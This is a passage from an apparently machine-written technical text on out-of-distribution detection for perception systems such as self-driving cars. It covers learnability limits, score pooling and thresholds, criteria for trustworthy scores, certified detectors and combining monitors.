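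Learning to detect novel inputs can be impossible even if they never overlap with familiar ones. A finite sample always leaves gaps, and it doesn't show whether a gap belongs to novel inputs or to familiar ones that haven't turned up yet. Fang and colleagues proved this impossibility for detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved it without restricting the detectors, even when the developer doesn't have to say beforehand how much data is enough.

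The problem becomes learnable if there is no overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the detector is flexible enough. Digital images technically meet the second condition, but there are so many possible images that this offers little reassurance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has 7,399 digits.

A more useful condition is that every novel input is more than a fixed distance from every familiar one. A monitor can then use a nearest-neighbour score with this distance as its threshold, accepting an input only if it is that close to a training example. Garov and Chaudhuri show that such a monitor never accepts a novel input, and that its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region.

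The number of examples it needs can be enormous. If examples must be about 0.1 apart, covering a line of length 1 takes about 10, a three-dimensional cube takes 1,000, and a ten-dimensional one takes 10 billion. Image features often have hundreds of dimensions, although real images may occupy only a small part of that space. The assumption is also hard to check, because nobody can measure the distance to an object that hasn't appeared yet. No such distance existed for the small network in the previous section that confused dogs with cats.

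Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. The theorems don't rule out a good detector for a particular car and road, but the developer has to state which condition makes one possible in that case.

### Choices that the formula leaves open

Even with a sound score for each pixel, a designer has to turn a million pixel scores into one decision. Suppose an ordinary pixel scores 0.05, while pixels on an unknown object score 0.9, as does an occasional noisy pixel. Three ways of pooling a million pixels give these results:

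| Image | Mean | Maximum | Mean of the 200 highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary road | 0.05000 | 0.90 with one noisy pixel, otherwise 0.05 | 0.054 with one noisy pixel, otherwise 0.05 |
| Object covering 200 pixels | 0.05017 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same object at twice the distance (50 pixels) | 0.05004 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The mean barely responds to the object, and any change in lighting would hide the difference. The maximum responds to a single noisy pixel. If each pixel had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being noisy, 63 percent of frames would contain at least one. Averaging the 200 highest pixel scores avoids both problems but assumes how large a dangerous object will appear. A better rule would score connected regions, count smaller ones at greater distances, and give more weight to the car's planned path than to the sky. Each of these choices depends on the hazard analysis.

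Combining frames requires similar choices. When the car halves its distance to an object, the object covers about four times as many pixels, while a dirty spot on the lens stays the same size and in the same place. A rule can use this difference if it tracks each suspicious region instead of only counting suspicious frames, but the growth takes time to show, and the car keeps moving in the meantime.

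Several scores also need a common scale before they are added. If a squared feature distance has a standard deviation of 39 on familiar images and a softmax score can't exceed 1, adding the two makes the softmax score almost irrelevant. A designer can subtract each score's familiar mean and divide by its standard deviation, but must still choose how to combine the results. Suppose the two scaled scores are independent and normally distributed on familiar images. For a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the monitor can reject an input when the sum exceeds 2.33 or, under a different rule, when either score exceeds about 1.95. An input with scores of 4 and −2 is rejected only by the separate limits, and one with scores of 1.8 and 1.8 only by the sum. The sum suits hazards that raise both scores slightly, while separate limits suit hazards that only one score can detect.

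For one pair of scores, theory says something about the weights. Paplhám and colleagues split a model's expected loss on an input into an aleatoric part, *A*, and an avoidable epistemic part, *E*. They prove that the best score for limiting both the total and the avoidable loss among accepted outputs has the form

*s* = (1 − *λ*)*A* + *λE*, with *λ* between ½ and 1

Suppose a blurred but familiar sign has *A* = 0.30 and *E* = 0.05, and a new sign design has *A* = 0.05 and *E* = 0.25. With *λ* = ½, which minimises total errors, the blurred sign scores higher (0.175 against 0.150). With *λ* = 1, which minimises avoidable errors, the new design scores higher (0.25 against 0.05). No single weighting is best for both rejection and novelty flags, because *λ* = ½ suits rejection while *λ* = 1 is closer to the right setting for a novelty flag. The proof uses the true values of *A* and *E*, which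 a car can only estimate.

The threshold may also have to depend on conditions. Suppose scores for familiar images average 0.2 by day and 0.4 at night, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.28 gives about 5 percent false alarms by day but rejects about 99 percent of familiar images at night. Raising it to 0.48 at night brings false alarms back to about 5 percent, but the monitor then accepts an object scoring 0.45 that it would have rejected by day, so two conditions can have equal false alarm rates without being equally safe. Each condition also needs its own evidence. Three levels of light, four kinds of weather and three kinds of road make 36 combinations, each with its own threshold. If supporting a 1 percent error limit takes 299 error-free outputs, doing so for each combination takes nearly 10,800 independent samples.

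A monitor could instead adjust its threshold using recent unlabelled scores. Scores can rise because familiar scenes now look different or because more novel objects are appearing, and both causes can produce exactly the same scores. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that, without labels or an assumption that separates the two cases, no procedure can control false alarms and keep its full detection rate.

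### Seven tests for a trustworthy formula

These limits suggest what a developer should ask of a score before relying on it:

1. *Stated meaning.* The developer can say what quantity the score estimates and which decision it supports.
2. *Order that tracks hazard.* Outputs with higher scores are more likely to lead to harm, within each important condition and kind of object as well as on average.
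3. *Stability under harmless changes.* The decision stays the same after a change that affects neither the model's output nor the danger, such as saving the image in another format.
4. *Known behaviour far from the data.* The score provably stays above the threshold once an input is far enough from the training data by a stated measure.
5. *Resistance to manipulation.* A small deliberate change can't push a dangerous input below the threshold.
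6. *Failures independent of the model's.* The monitor is no more likely to miss a problem when the model has made an error.
7. *Testability.* Developers can afford to collect evidence that would reveal a failure of the other six.

The first test matters even for Cheng and colleagues, who only need to count errors among accepted outputs, because without a stated meaning for the score, nobody knows which errors to count. *Position* (2026) objects that predictive uncertainty mixes ambiguity within the domain with doubt about whether an input belongs to it. A developer who measures only one of these could easily assume the score covers both. Some requirements also refer to a probability. Sicking and colleagues give the example of a medical system that must not label a scan unless it is 99.5 percent certain. A feature distance of 40 can't show whether that condition holds.

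A score's stability has to be judged against the model's behavior. If slight blur makes the detector miss a pedestrian, a score that doesn't change is faulty.

Developers can most reasonably relax the test for resistance to manipulation. An attacker who can alter a car's camera images may have easier ways to cause harm, and an accidental change is unlikely to be the worst possible one. A score used for rejection must pass the second and seventh tests. If the order of the scores doesn't track hazard, no threshold will separate dangerous outputs from safe ones, and if nobody can test the score, a safety case can't use it.

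### How the score families compare

No family passes all seven tests:

| Test | Output scores | Repeated runs | Feature scores | Input scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated meaning | Doubt between known labels | Disagreement about labels | Distance in learned features | Clear for brightness, unclear for density |
| Order tracks hazard | Often, for known classes | Often, for known classes | Varies with the features | Weakly |
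| Stable under harmless changes | Usually | Usually | Varies with the features | Often not |
| Known behaviour far from the data | No, with ReLU networks | No guarantee | No guarantee | Yes for simple statistics |
| Resists manipulation | No | No | No | No |
| Fails independently of the model | No | Partly, if members differ | No, if it uses the model's features | More than the others |
| Testable | For known faults | For known faults | For known faults | For known faults |

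Ensembles are not guaranteed to be uncertain far from the training data, because all their members can become confident in the same label there. Feature scores are not guaranteed to detect distant inputs either, because a network can map such inputs to familiar features. The nearest-neighbour score also scales features to length one, which discards their original length even though it might have helped identify unusual inputs.

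The ranking of methods depends on the task. In the tests of *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at detecting images very different from the training data, although the single network had performed well at choosing which predictions to reject. Evidential models, which include the Dirichlet approach, were among the worst at detection. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods on images that many people had labelled, using the spread of human answers as a substitute for the true probabilities. Some methods ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another.

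*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tries to combine the strengths of the two families. Its method uses a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions, and widens that set when an input's features differ from the training features, so it doesn't rely only on disagreement about labels. In the paper's comparison, the method achieved the highest AUROC both for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data and for those that are very different from it. But the paper doesn't claim to answer the criticism by Li and colleagues, and the method still can't detect differences that the features don't capture.

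The row on manipulation is based on attacks on real detectors. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, started from images of pure noise and changed them slightly to raise a detector's confidence. Every earlier method they tried, including the Mahalanobis distance and Monte Carlo dropout, failed on at least one data set. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) found that a detector is highly unlikely to withstand small changes to every pixel unless its training included such attacks.

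### Certified detectors

Some methods replace the missing guarantees with proofs. Meinke and Hein estimate one density for familiar images and another for a broad background collection of images, then mix the network's probabilities with equal ones. With *K* classes and equal weight on the two densities,

*p*(class | *x*) = (*r* · softmax + 1/*K*) / (*r* + 1), where *r* = *p*_familiar(*x*)/*p*_background(*x*)

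For ten classes and a softmax probability of 0.99, the result is 0.98 if *r* is 100, 0.55 if *r* is 1 and 0.11 if *r* is 0.01. Both densities are sums of bell-shaped curves, and the background curves are wider, so *r* falls to zero far from the data. Every class then gets nearly the same probability, even if the underlying ReLU network gives one class a probability close to 1.

This method passes the fourth test, but it depends on a guess about the background and a chosen measure of distance between images. An image of an unknown animal on an ordinary road may be close to the training images by that measure, in which case the proof doesn't cover it.

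*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) calculates an upper limit on a network's confidence that holds for every image within a permitted range of small changes. The method replaces each pixel value with an interval, and each layer computes the lowest and highest values it could produce. For example, if a unit computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The intervals at the last layer give the limit on confidence, which training then lowers on a large set of unrelated images. Because some of those images resemble familiar ones, one version lowers the limit only for the easiest 80 percent.

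The following AUROCs are for CIFAR-10 networks detecting CIFAR-100 images, with an attacker who may change each colour value by 1 percent of its range:

| Training | No attack | Strongest attack tried | Guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Training on attacked images | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Certified, easiest 80% of unrelated images | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
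| Certified, all unrelated images | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

Outlier exposure performs best without an attack and worst under one. Training on attacked images appears to perform best under attack, but its guarantee is zero because the calculation couldn't rule out a stronger attack, which may not exist. The certified networks have nonzero guarantees, but these are close to chance or below it. Results are much better when familiar and unfamiliar images differ more. A certified network trained on house numbers had a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1 percent for detecting CIFAR-10 images, even though the attacker could make changes three times as large.

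Each certificate covers only small changes to an image that the developer already has. It doesn't cover a sticker that changes a few pixels a lot, or an object that looks unlike anything in the test set. Certification therefore helps with the fifth test, but not with detecting new objects in general.

### Specifications, narrow domains and several monitors

Other partial answers change what the score has to detect. An explicit specification describes acceptable conditions in measurable terms, such as rainfall below 10 millimetres an hour or a visible lane edge. Cheng and colleagues point out that a detector can check such limits without producing an uncertainty estimate. A rain gauge's reading has a clear meaning, engineers can test the gauge, and it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as a camera-based neural network. But a specification covers only the attributes that somebody thought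 to include, and it may leave out others, such as wet leaves on the lens.

A restricted domain can make the distance condition true by design because, unlike a public road, it can have rules about what may lie on the ground. Suppose a warehouse robot drives only on a flat floor, and every object that could matter is at least 5 centimetres high. A laser measures height with a standard error of 1 centimetre, and the monitor flags any point above 3 centimetres. About 0.1 percent of measurements of the empty floor cause a false alarm, and about 2 percent of measurements at the top of a 5-centimetre object miss it. The monitor doesn't identify objects, so it works as well for a new object as for a familiar one. It misses holes, and possibly glass, so the developer must keep both out of the warehouse or detect them another way.

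Different monitors can catch inputs that the others miss. Jaziri and colleagues compute several statistics while a diffusion model repeatedly removes noise from an image. One statistic separates flipped or partly covered images from ordinary ones, and another is better at detecting images from a different collection. Keeping the statistics separate also helps identify the kind of change, which engineers need to know when reviewing a novelty flag. But different images can still have the same value for every statistic, so adding more statistics shrinks the blind spot without removing it.

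A second monitor adds less when it misses the same objects as the first. If each misses 20 percent of dangerous objects independently, together they miss 4 percent. If 10 percent of the objects are invisible to both and the remaining misses are independent, together they miss about 11 percent. A third monitor of the same kind would lower this only to about 10 percent and would add its own false alarms. A monitor with a different sensor may help more, since a radar can detect an object that looks exactly like the road to a camera.
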